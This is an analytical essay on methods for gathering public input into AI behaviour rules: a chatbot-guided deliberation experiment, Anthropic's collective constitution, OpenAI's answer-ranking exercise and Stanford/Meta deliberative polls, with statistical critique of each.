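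Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the idea on 1,173 Americans recruited online. Each person read a short factual briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They rated the policy from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes either talking to a chatbot, writing down their thoughts in response to fixed questions, or watching an unrelated video. They then rated the policy again, joined two other people for a ten-minute text chat, and gave a final rating.

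The chatbot and the written exercise both asked people what their view was and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason, but the chatbot could adapt its questions to the answers. It was instructed to keep to two or three sentences, to take no side and not to press people to become less extreme. The group chats had no moderator. The chatbot took no part in them and, unlike some AI mediators, drafted nothing for the group.

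One participant thought that people who receive public help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how a work requirement would operate in practice, and later how it would fit with the participant's remark that people need to be healthy to work. The participant noticed that the requirement could be circular, since people might need healthcare before they could do the work that would entitle them to it. In the group chat, the participant said that the policy might unfairly hurt people with health problems. This exchange illustrates the chatbot's purpose well, but the researchers selected it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such exchanges happened.

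To compare the 391 groups, Li and colleagues had an AI model score every relevant message on a version of the Discourse Quality Index. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written down their thoughts (d = 0.27). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A typical chatbot group would rank at about the 62nd percentile of the video groups. The gain over the video was only 0.23 points on an index that runs to roughly 15. Written reflection made no detectable difference to the discussion.

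The gain appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38 compared with the video) and was close to zero in the rest. That makes sense, because the ability to answer an opponent is of little use in a group that already agrees. But only 88 groups lacked disagreement, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

Disagreement seems to matter more for the drift to extremes. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most extreme), people in one-sided groups went from 2.08 before the chat to 2.39 afterwards, while those in mixed groups barely moved, from 1.92 to 1.96. The researchers didn't choose at random which groups would be one-sided, so other differences may have contributed. One-sided groups that used the chatbot drifted slightly less than those that didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. An organiser who wants to prevent drift should consider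 the mix of views in each group before considering a chatbot.

### An AI judge and a ten-minute chat

Gemma, an open model from Google, was both the chatbot and the judge that scored the discussions. An AI judge may give higher scores to arguments like its own, which could favor the group that the chatbot had coached for seven minutes. A second Google model ranked the groups in a similar order, but it may have the same bias.

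Human raters also scored a sample of 108 messages. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's on the 89 messages that both considered relevant. That is respectable, but the two gave the same total for only 15 per cent of the messages, and their scores on respect for groups were almost uncorrelated.

Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between the conditions rather than create one. The result would be misleading only if the judge gave inflated scores to people who had used the chatbot. The human sample had 36 messages from each condition, far too few to check this. A better test would be to have people score a few thousand messages without knowing which condition each came from.

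The index may also reward a habit of phrasing. A participant who writes "I understand that this helps the police, but" gets credit for acknowledging a counterargument, which the chatbot had just asked participants to do. The written exercise also asked for this but produced no gain, so the request alone can't explain the result. Still, the researchers' measure of quality is close to what the chatbot trained people to do.

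Ten minutes of text chat is a very short deliberation. Participants sent about nine messages each, had no experts to question and took no factual test. Li and colleagues didn't contact them again, so they couldn't measure whether any effects lasted. The study also didn't test whether a better-prepared group would still have an advantage after a weekend of deliberation, by which time the others might have caught up.

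People who had not used the chatbot showed some signs of catching up after a ten-minute group chat. After the initial seven-minute exercise, chatbot users had reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than people who had written or watched the video, and more empathy with opponents than people who had written. After the group chat, most of the differences in attitudes were no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that a real discussion gave everyone else what the chatbot had provided early. That may be partly right, but several of the estimates hardly shrank and had mainly become less certain. The chatbot's lead over the video in understanding opponents went from 0.24 to 0.21 on a seven-point scale, and its lead in empathy rose from 0.12 to 0.24.

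Written reflection led more people to admit that they lacked knowledge about the policy. About 42 per cent of those who wrote did so, compared with 22 per cent of those who talked to the chatbot. The discussion scores would not show this effect, and the admission didn't improve people's arguments. But a developer would want to know that four in ten people felt unsure about a rule before treating their ratings as judgements.

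### Whether equal movement rules out steering

The chatbot changed when people moved more than how far they moved in total.

| Change in opinion | Chatbot | Writing | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| People who switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion, in scale points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
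| Average size of change from start to finish, in scale points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video had nothing to do with the policies, so the 17.4 per cent in the last column is probably mostly noise. The chatbot led about 13 more people in every hundred to change their rating than the video did. By the end, total movement was nearly the same in all three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot does not systematically steer people.

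Equal movement can't establish that on its own. The figures measure gross change, so they could be the same even if nearly all the movement in the chatbot condition had gone in one direction.

Direction is the better test, and Li and colleagues report that it didn't differ between the conditions. The chatbot also didn't leave people noticeably less extreme than the video did, so there is no sign that it pushed everyone towards the middle. This is reassuring about large effects, but with only about 130 people for each policy in each condition, the experiment could easily miss a push of a quarter of a standard deviation on one policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully neutral chatbot could steer opinion without anyone intending it.

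People also gave their final ratings after talking to each other, which may have undone some of the chatbot's influence. In the chatbot condition, people moved an average total of 0.97 points before and during the discussion but ended up an average of only 0.73 points from where they had started, so some must have moved one way and then back. A developer that used the chatbot to prepare people for a survey, and skipped the discussion to save money, would record their opinions before any such correction could happen.

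Most participants thought the chatbot was neutral, but a slight slant is hard to notice. A chatbot can influence people without recommending an answer. This one could raise an opposing consideration of its own choosing, and in the last two minutes it summarized the person's views. A summary that made a hesitant supporter sound slightly more hesitant could affect their next rating, and they might well accept it as fair.

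Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, ideally from different companies, and giving each chatbot the same neutral instructions. If people's opinions after seven minutes depended on which company's chatbot they had talked to, the questions would not have been neutral, even if each conversation seemed fair.

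## Anthropic and OpenAI: public input with almost no deliberation

The chatbot experiment gave people seven minutes to prepare and ten minutes to talk. Two of the best-documented attempts to put public views into an AI model's rules included no discussion. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans vote on one-sentence rules for a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from around the world rank a chatbot's answers. Researchers on both projects later wrote that more deliberation would improve the method.

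### Anthropic in 2023: from votes to a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. In pilots without this filter, the researchers received more junk responses, even though they tried other ways of explaining the subject.

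The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than reading about generative AI and then discussing it. In effect, they selected people who already knew something about AI instead of informing participants, so those who knew least had no say in how AI should behave.

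Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything that training on a constitution couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements. The average participant cast about 38 votes, enough to cover only one in seven of those 275.

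Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by what Polis's designers call group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 86 per cent of each group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If everyone in one group and 72 per cent of the other agreed, it would score 0.72, although average support across two equal-sized groups would still be 86 per cent. The formula therefore protects a minority from rules it dislikes much more than the majority does.

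The cut-off came out at 0.723, so the first of those statements would have entered the constitution and the second would not. Huang and colleagues got this number by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had as many, partly so that the training method would work without changes. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement got about 140, or 70 from each group. With 70 votes, 85 per cent support has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a second sample could easily have moved many statements across the cut-off.

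The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) gives the final count as 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own list. Even this light rewording changed what people had agreed to. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Someone can want a chatbot to be respectful without wanting it to pick the most respectful answer every time, especially if a blunter answer would be clearer.

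### How the trained model differed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard one, and kept everything else the same. The table shows how the two models did on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and in comparisons by human raters. The comparisons are reported as Elo scores, where a higher score means that raters preferred the model's answers more often.

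| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. With a gap of 22 Elo points, the higher-rated model wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, so few users would notice the difference.

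On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. This doesn't show that the public writes better rules than a company's staff, because the study compared only one public list with one company list. A list by different staff might have done as well.

The public model was also slightly worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the lower score isn't a failure, because participants had asked for an impartial chatbot.

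The public model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers had written such prompts to bring out differences, so they don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. The study also didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

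### What the voters did not get

Participants had a page of instructions and some frequently asked questions, but no balanced briefing and no experts. They could read other people's statements but couldn't ask anyone the reasons for them. They saw no examples of how a chatbot might behave under a rule. They didn't get to vote again after seeing how others had voted, or after the list of statements was merged and reworded.

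Participants also didn't have to say which rule should take priority when two conflicted. Under the public constitution, the model should be as helpful to the user, as law-abiding and as truthful as possible, and should also choose the answer that is "least scary". But an honest answer about a dangerous symptom may well be frightening. Participants could support both truthfulness and reassurance, so the model had to choose between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such trade-offs need much more human input. They also suggest showing people examples of behaviour and letting them deliberate with one another.

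Anthropic has since consulted many more people, but about other things. It used an AI interviewer to question 81,000 users of its Claude models. Then in June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a survey series, Anthropic Public Record, based on responses from 51,993 Americans. The survey asked about people's hopes and fears for AI, its use at work and how government should regulate it. Sixty-four per cent were worried about job losses and 71 per cent wanted government involvement. These answers are useful for public policy, but they give little guidance on what a chatbot should do when honesty and reassurance conflict.

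Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly and links the findings to its proposals for government policy, not to Claude's rules. For the constitution published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues credit Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers.

### OpenAI in 2025: ranking answers

OpenAI avoided the problem of abstract principles by asking about particular cases. Its participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person was given 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons, scored some criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. Three of the answers were meant to cover a realistic range of opinions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the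 fourth.

To check whether these rankings matched the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, an AI model that reads the Spec and ranks the same four answers according to it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

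The 80 per cent agreement figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI's reference to "pairwise preferences" suggests that agreement means putting a pair of answers in the same order. If so, random rankings would agree half the time. Four answers make six pairs, so a participant and the ranker would typically agree on nearly five of the six. That equals 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on Kendall's τ, the measure that Goyal and colleagues used to track opinion mixing.

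Whether 0.6 is good depends on how much participants agreed with one another. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, no ranker can match the preferences of more than 80 per cent of them on that pair. The Spec might therefore fit public opinion about as well as any single set of defaults could, or it might fit much less well.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The ranker may sometimes agree with people because it has learned what they like, not because it is following the Spec. OpenAI could test this by running the ranker again without the Spec. If agreement fell only from 80 to 75 per cent, we could learn very little about the Spec from the headline figure.

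### From rankings to rules

OpenAI concentrated on the biggest gaps and tried two ways of turning them into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model then checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but one researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

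Both methods involve guessing why a participant prefers an answer. Someone who prefers a frank answer about one politician may want frankness about all politicians, or may just dislike that one. OpenAI concedes that the only way to be sure would be to go back and ask people about the proposed rule and its effects on the model. It didn't do this, so participants never saw the final proposals.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new version specifies content for a broad audience and adds that the rule applies to content about any politician, party or campaign. This clarifies the rule without changing it much.

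OpenAI set aside two more ambitious proposals. Many participants wanted the chatbot to produce political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle, but it wanted more research and better safeguards first.

These may well have been sensible decisions, but OpenAI's reviewers had considered things that participants had no reason to think about. The reviewers were thinking about a campaign that could write a different leaflet for each of ten million voters, whereas someone ranking four replies to one user was only judging a leaflet for that voter. OpenAI says that participants judged cases in isolation and didn't weigh the trade-offs, for example between allowing erotica and protecting children. It concludes that people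 need more context and more time to deliberate.

The exercise did include deliberation in a sense, but only among OpenAI's staff. We can't tell whether participants would still have supported tailored political content after hearing the argument about scale. Keeping the deliberation internal also makes the decision harder to defend to outsiders. In Anthropic's survey, only 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent who trusted independent experts. A sceptic can't tell whether OpenAI rejected a proposal because it seemed dangerous or because it was inconvenient. OpenAI could have sent its objections to a few hundred of the original participants and asked them to rank the answers again, which would have taken days rather than months.

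### Whether the public shaped the 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite of the Spec doesn't seem to have come from a public input exercise. OpenAI attributes the change to the growing abilities of its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) covers the revision in some detail without mentioning any consultation beforehand. OpenAI asked people afterwards where they disagreed with the new balance, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

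Earlier input may still have influenced the Spec. In its March 2026 account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI attributes many changes since 2024 to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so some changes prompted by participants may have survived. But dozens of OpenAI staff have written parts of the Spec and company reviewers approve the final text, so it would be hard to trace any particular rule to the people who ranked answers in 2025.

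Under one new passage, the model should consider what a user might want after learning more, noticing overlooked consequences or thinking longer. But it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A company makes much the same kind of guess when it overrules participants in a public consultation because it thinks better-informed people would agree with it.

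### What quick surveys do well

Quick input still has advantages, most obviously breadth. An assembly of 40 people can't include more than one or two from each of 19 countries, and it is far too small to compare opinion across all 50 US states, as Anthropic's survey did. Quick input also takes less of people's time. If the Polis participants took half an hour each, they spent about 500 hours altogether, less than half the time spent by the 29 people who finished the Snohomish assembly.

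Speed also matters because a developer may revise its rules several times a year. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans took two weeks in June 2023 to rank the AI risks that worried them most, and OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results. Their top priority was avoiding overreliance on systems that people don't understand, and worries about too much regulation came last. But a ranking shows only what people care about more, so most participants could still have worried about too much regulation. Six of them later discussed the results with OpenAI, which gave it some of the reasoning behind the ranking but couldn't show how the other 994 would have responded to the same conversation.

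Organisers can also repeat a quick survey with new people. The Collective Intelligence Project does this in Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys on AI. In the sixth round, 38 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* notes that this finding has held steady in every round. That stability is good evidence that a second sample would give the same answer, but it isn't evidence that people would still agree after thinking about what letting AI make those decisions would involve.

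A quick survey can ask people to weigh a trade-off. The same round asked about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or moving money. About eight in ten people preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made them slower. This question is more useful than asking whether agents should respect people's wishes, because it shows whether people would accept slower agents in exchange. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that the organisers designed the round to explore such trade-offs and to inform a separate forum where people would discuss them at length.

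Finally, there are questions on which people already agree. Huang and colleagues measured division on each Polis statement as

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 85 per cent agreed, 10 per cent disagreed and 5 per cent passed. When support is this high, only a very large shift would change the result. If 90 per cent of people support a rule, it would keep a bare majority even after a fall of 39 points, which is how far Dallas Republicans' support for sending undocumented immigrants home dropped. A developer can reasonably save its long meetings for harder subjects, such as the limits of political speech, which stood out in OpenAI's rankings.

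### A popular rule with a hidden cost

High agreement can mislead, though, when a rule has a drawback that nobody has mentioned. One of the researchers' starting statements in Polis was that the AI should never provide information "unless it's very confident about its validity". Enough people agreed for a slightly softer version to enter the public constitution, presumably because they didn't want a chatbot that makes things up.

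Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 health questions. It answers 700 with high confidence, and 98 per cent of those answers are right. It answers the other 300 with less confidence, and 80 per cent of those are right.

| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 926 | 74 | 0 |
| Answer only when very confident | 686 | 14 | 300 |

The rule prevents 60 wrong answers, but it also withholds 240 right ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. In general, if the chance of being right is p, withholding the answer makes sense when

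harm of a wrong answer / benefit of a right answer > p / (1 − p)

The ratio is 4 when p is 0.8 and 19 when p is 0.95, so a rule that required 95 per cent confidence would suit only questions where mistakes were very serious.

A person who sees these figures might keep the rule for drug doses and drop it for questions about which foods contain iron. She might also prefer that the chatbot answer and say how sure it is, an option the statement didn't offer. This could well be popular, since OpenAI's participants largely agreed with the Spec's guidance on expressing uncertainty. Another person might see the same figures and support the rule more strongly because he thinks 74 wrong answers about health are far too many. Anyone voting on the rule needs to know about its side effects, though they don't determine what people should think.

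A developer could cheaply test whether explaining the rule's side effects affects support for it. It could show 500 randomly chosen participants the rule alone, and another 500 the rule with the table and a short argument on each side. If support was 85 per cent in one group and 60 in the other, the gap would far exceed the margin of error of about 6 points, and the rule would be a good candidate for the longer discussion that deliberative polls on AI provide. Similar support in both groups would be harder to interpret. In New Haven and Tanzania, information did little to change opinions until people attended discussion sessions, so support for a rule could hold up in this test and still fall after a weekend of discussion.

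## Deliberative polls on AI products and policy: which answers changed

People in a deliberative poll on AI answer questions before and after they deliberate. Their first answers are in effect a quick survey, and their later answers show what that survey would have missed. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls since 2023, most with Meta.

### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

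The largest of these polls took place in October 2023 and asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels and found 5,476 who were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 deliberated, and 1,108 of the controls answered both questionnaires.

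Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against 38 proposals, then met online over a weekend in 166 small groups of about ten people, according to Stanford CDDRL. Stanford's automated moderator ran the discussions and helped each group choose questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Even ten hours of discussion would have allowed only about 16 minutes per proposal. The control group received no briefing and attended no sessions. The later polls used much the same design.

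The comparison with the control group is useful but imperfect. Only 39 per cent of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74 per cent of the controls completed the second survey, which took much less effort. YouGov weighted both groups by age, gender and education, but this doesn't remove other differences between people who give up a weekend to deliberate and those who don't. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event.

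### What moved on chatbots

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). In the table, the effect is the change among participants minus the change among controls.

| Proposal for AI chatbots | Country | Participants | Controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
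| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | +0.99 |
| Respond to the user's emotional cues, if the user knows | Germany | 7.02 → 7.42 | 6.82 → 6.60 | +0.62 |
| Be as human-like as possible without telling the user | Germany | 2.76 → 2.07 | 3.53 → 3.02 | −0.19 |
| Keep to friendly companionship, not romance | United States | 7.50 → 7.55 | 7.49 → 7.30 | +0.25 |
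| Use online activity to personalise conversations | United States | 5.18 → 5.07 | 5.54 → 5.48 | −0.04 |

The first four effects are statistically significant and the last three are not. The fifth row shows why a control group matters. German participants turned sharply against chatbots that imitate humans without saying so, but so did the control group of Germans who stayed at home, and the event accounts for only 0.19 of the 0.69-point fall. Across 25 proposals with full figures, about half of the changes that were significant among participants were still significant after comparison with the control group. Some of the others may also be real, because subtracting the control group's change adds uncertainty.

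Chang and colleagues report 30 significant effects across the four countries, out of 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the weekend clearly changed some opinions, though not by much. On the 26 proposals with average ratings from before and after the weekend, the average rating moved by about a third of a point, ignoring direction. The average change in the 21 earlier deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues studied would be 0.92 points on this scale. The changes may have been smaller here because 38 proposals were too many for one weekend, or because many of the proposals were popular from the start, which left people less to change their minds about.

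Some of the German effects may not be real. Five of the eight significant ones concern proposals on which participants and controls differed at the start, and in all five the effect narrowed the gap. Chance differences between two groups tend to shrink in the next survey, so we would expect this if part of the starting gap was chance. On whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, German participants started at 3.77 and controls at 4.83. Participants then rose by about half a point, but the arguments may have had little to do with it. The large Brazilian effect in the first row is more convincing, because participants there started below the controls and moved further away.

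### Whether unfamiliar questions and trade-offs moved more

The New Haven poll suggested that opinions shift most on issues people haven't thought about. People probably also shift more on a trade-off than on a broad principle, because a principle gives them little to argue over. The chatbot poll allows a rough test of both ideas.

Of the 35 proposals rated from 0 to 10 and compared with controls, seven state a broad principle, such as that chatbots should be inoffensive by default. Twenty-one involve a trade-off between two aims, such as personal service and privacy. The other seven concern design options that probably few people had considered, such as whether a chatbot built for one task should refuse all other questions.

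| Kind of proposal | Proposals | Average effect, ignoring direction | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad principle | 7 | 0.27 | 3 of 28 |
| Trade-off | 21 | 0.32 | 19 of 84 |
| Unfamiliar design option | 7 | 0.26 | 6 of 28 |

The average change is nearly the same in every row, and random variation alone would produce an average of perhaps 0.2 in each. Trade-offs and unfamiliar options produced significant results about twice as often as principles, but six of the 19 significant results for trade-offs come from two proposals about past conversations. Sorting the proposals also required judgement, although moving a few borderline ones makes little difference to the averages.

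The share of people who answered "don't know" before the event is a less subjective measure of unfamiliarity. Across 25 proposals, its correlation with the size of the effect is about −0.1, which is close to zero. This doesn't refute the New Haven explanation, because testing it requires some familiar topics, and nearly everything on this agenda was fairly new to the public in 2023.

On unfamiliar questions, the weekend mostly seems to have given opinions to people who had none. Before the event, 23.5 per cent of American participants didn't know whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role. Afterwards 12.9 per cent didn't know, and support for refusing had risen from 42.7 to 58.3 per cent. People who had no opinion before the event could account for up to 11 of those 16 points. The average rating rose by only 0.28 more than it did among controls,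 a difference that could be due to chance. A developer should therefore look at opposition and "don't know" answers as well as support.

### Safeguards

A much clearer pattern is that support for proposals that differ mainly in a safeguard moved further apart after the event. Before it, 44 per cent of American participants favoured letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, and 67 per cent favoured it if the user knew. Afterwards the figures were 34 and 75 per cent, so the gap grew from 24 points to 41. Among controls, the average ratings of the two versions also moved apart, but less than half as far.

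The agenda contained six such pairs. In each, the effect for the version with the safeguard minus the effect for the version without it shows how much more the safeguard came to matter.

| Safeguard | Average gain across four countries, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The user knows the chatbot uses past conversations | 0.81 |
| The user knows how human-like the chatbot is meant to be | 0.57 |
| The chatbot leaves out national organisations' views that violate human rights or marginalise groups | 0.41 |
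| The same for local organisations' views | 0.34 |
| The user permits the chatbot to use online activity | 0.23 |
| A person knows that someone is using AI help in their relationship | 0.11 |

The safeguard gained in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the two exceptions both concern relationships. The same people rated every proposal, so the comparisons aren't independent, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be noise. Discussion seems to have made people pay more attention to the conditions attached to a proposal, whatever they thought of the proposal itself. The briefing, which set out the pros and cons of both versions, may also have shown participants which difference the organisers considered important.

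Participants already preferred the version with the safeguard in all 24 cases before any discussion. A quick survey that offered both versions would therefore have pointed a developer to the right one every time, though it would have understated how strongly people preferred it. One that asked only whether chatbots should remember past conversations would have missed the distinction between them.

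### Seven changes of side in 104 results

A developer choosing a rule cares less about the average than about whether more people support the rule than oppose it. Chang and colleagues give the percentages on each side for 26 of the proposals in each of the four countries, for a total of 104 results. The larger side changed after deliberation in seven of those results.

- Spain and the United States turned against using past conversations without telling the user. Support in Spain fell from 45 to 38 per cent while opposition rose from 36 to 47.
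- Brazil, Spain and the United States turned against letting an AI assistant give answers that some people might find offensive.
- On whether chatbots should be human-like at all, Spain moved in favour, from 38 to 54 per cent, and Germany moved against, from 42 to 40 per cent in favour and from 37 to 45 per cent against.

In all seven cases, the side that lost its lead had started with less than half of participants, so no proposal went from majority support to majority opposition, or the reverse. Only the two results on past conversations show a significant effect relative to controls. On offensive assistants, American controls moved 0.58 points against the idea while participants moved only 0.14, so the discussion probably did not cause the participants' shift. The comparison with controls does not include the general question about human-like chatbots.

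American participants also changed their favourite answer on how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a machine. Before the weekend, the most popular option was a notice in every reply, which 34 per cent chose. Afterwards only 19 per cent chose it, while 39 per cent preferred a single notice at registration and 37 per cent preferred periodic reminders. Almost everyone wanted some notice, both before and after. Support for a notice in every reply probably fell because participants had thought about what it would be like to read the same warning repeatedly. This may be the poll's most useful result for a product team, although the two-point gap between the leading options doesn't settle which to build.

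### AI glasses: stronger opinions on the same side

Smart glasses with a camera and an AI assistant raise questions that most people have had less occasion to consider. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed them in another poll sponsored by Meta. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports these changes, among others:

| Proposal | Average rating | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use AI glasses there | 6.53 → 7.83 | 63% → 80% |
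| There are no rules for using them in public | 4.24 → 3.20 | 36% → 24% |
| The glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 7.95 → 8.59 | 73% → 86% |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 4.05 → 4.25 | 32% → 39% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask permission first | 5.57 → 5.61 | 41% → 46% |
| Companies decide how people use them in public | 3.06 → 3.18 | 23% → 24% |

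The first three changes in average rating are statistically significant. Of the 33 items with figures for both sides, 16 changed significantly, but the majority stayed on the same side on all 33. A developer deciding these questions by majority would therefore have made the same choices with the answers from before the event as with those from after it.

The lab surveyed a control group twice, but its report compares that group with participants only at the start, so some of the 16 changes may have happened without deliberation. In the 2023 poll, about half of the similar changes became too small or uncertain to count once the researchers accounted for the control group.

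Participants also didn't settle who should make the rules in public places. By the end, 65 per cent opposed having no rules, but 46 per cent opposed rules made by governments (39 per cent were in favour) and 63 per cent opposed rules made by companies. The most popular option, with 68 per cent in favour, was for people to decide for themselves based on social norms. These views are compatible if people think of norms as a kind of rule, as they do when they expect others not to film in a changing room. But a company couldn't use these answers to decide whether its glasses should show a recording light.

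Answers differed clearly by country. The lab's parallel report on India, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), covers 261 people who deliberated in Hindi. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that Indian participants slightly preferred that governments decide how people use the glasses in public. Americans did not adopt that view after a weekend of discussion, so an organiser with a limited budget might learn more about this question from a short survey in ten countries than from a long discussion in one.

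The participants learned some facts but not others. The share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 38 to 55 per cent. The share who could say what kind of data such models learn from barely changed, from 12 to 13 per cent. Knowing about training data matters a good deal for deciding what a company may do with footage of you, though probably little for deciding whether a stranger may film you.

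### AI agents and a law that changed

In October 2024, Meta held a poll on AI agents in which 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants liked agents remembering their preferences if users opted in, but liked it less as a default. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything.

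Meta, Microsoft, PayPal, Oracle, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere then sponsored a poll in November 2025, with 503 participants in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalised an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, as long as the agent asked about it and didn't guess from their language or location.

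These two accounts describe the direction of opinion without percentages, so we can't tell whether any majority changed sides. On approval, the Collective Intelligence Project's quick international survey used a well-written question that mentioned the drawback of slower agents, and it seems to have produced the same broad answer as a deliberative poll with six corporate sponsors. The discussions may have been more useful for finding out which safeguards people had in mind.

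Another difficulty with polls on public policy is that the policy can change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll based on Colorado's AI law, which covered systems that make predictions and decisions about people, such as in hiring, health care and housing. The participants were 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems.

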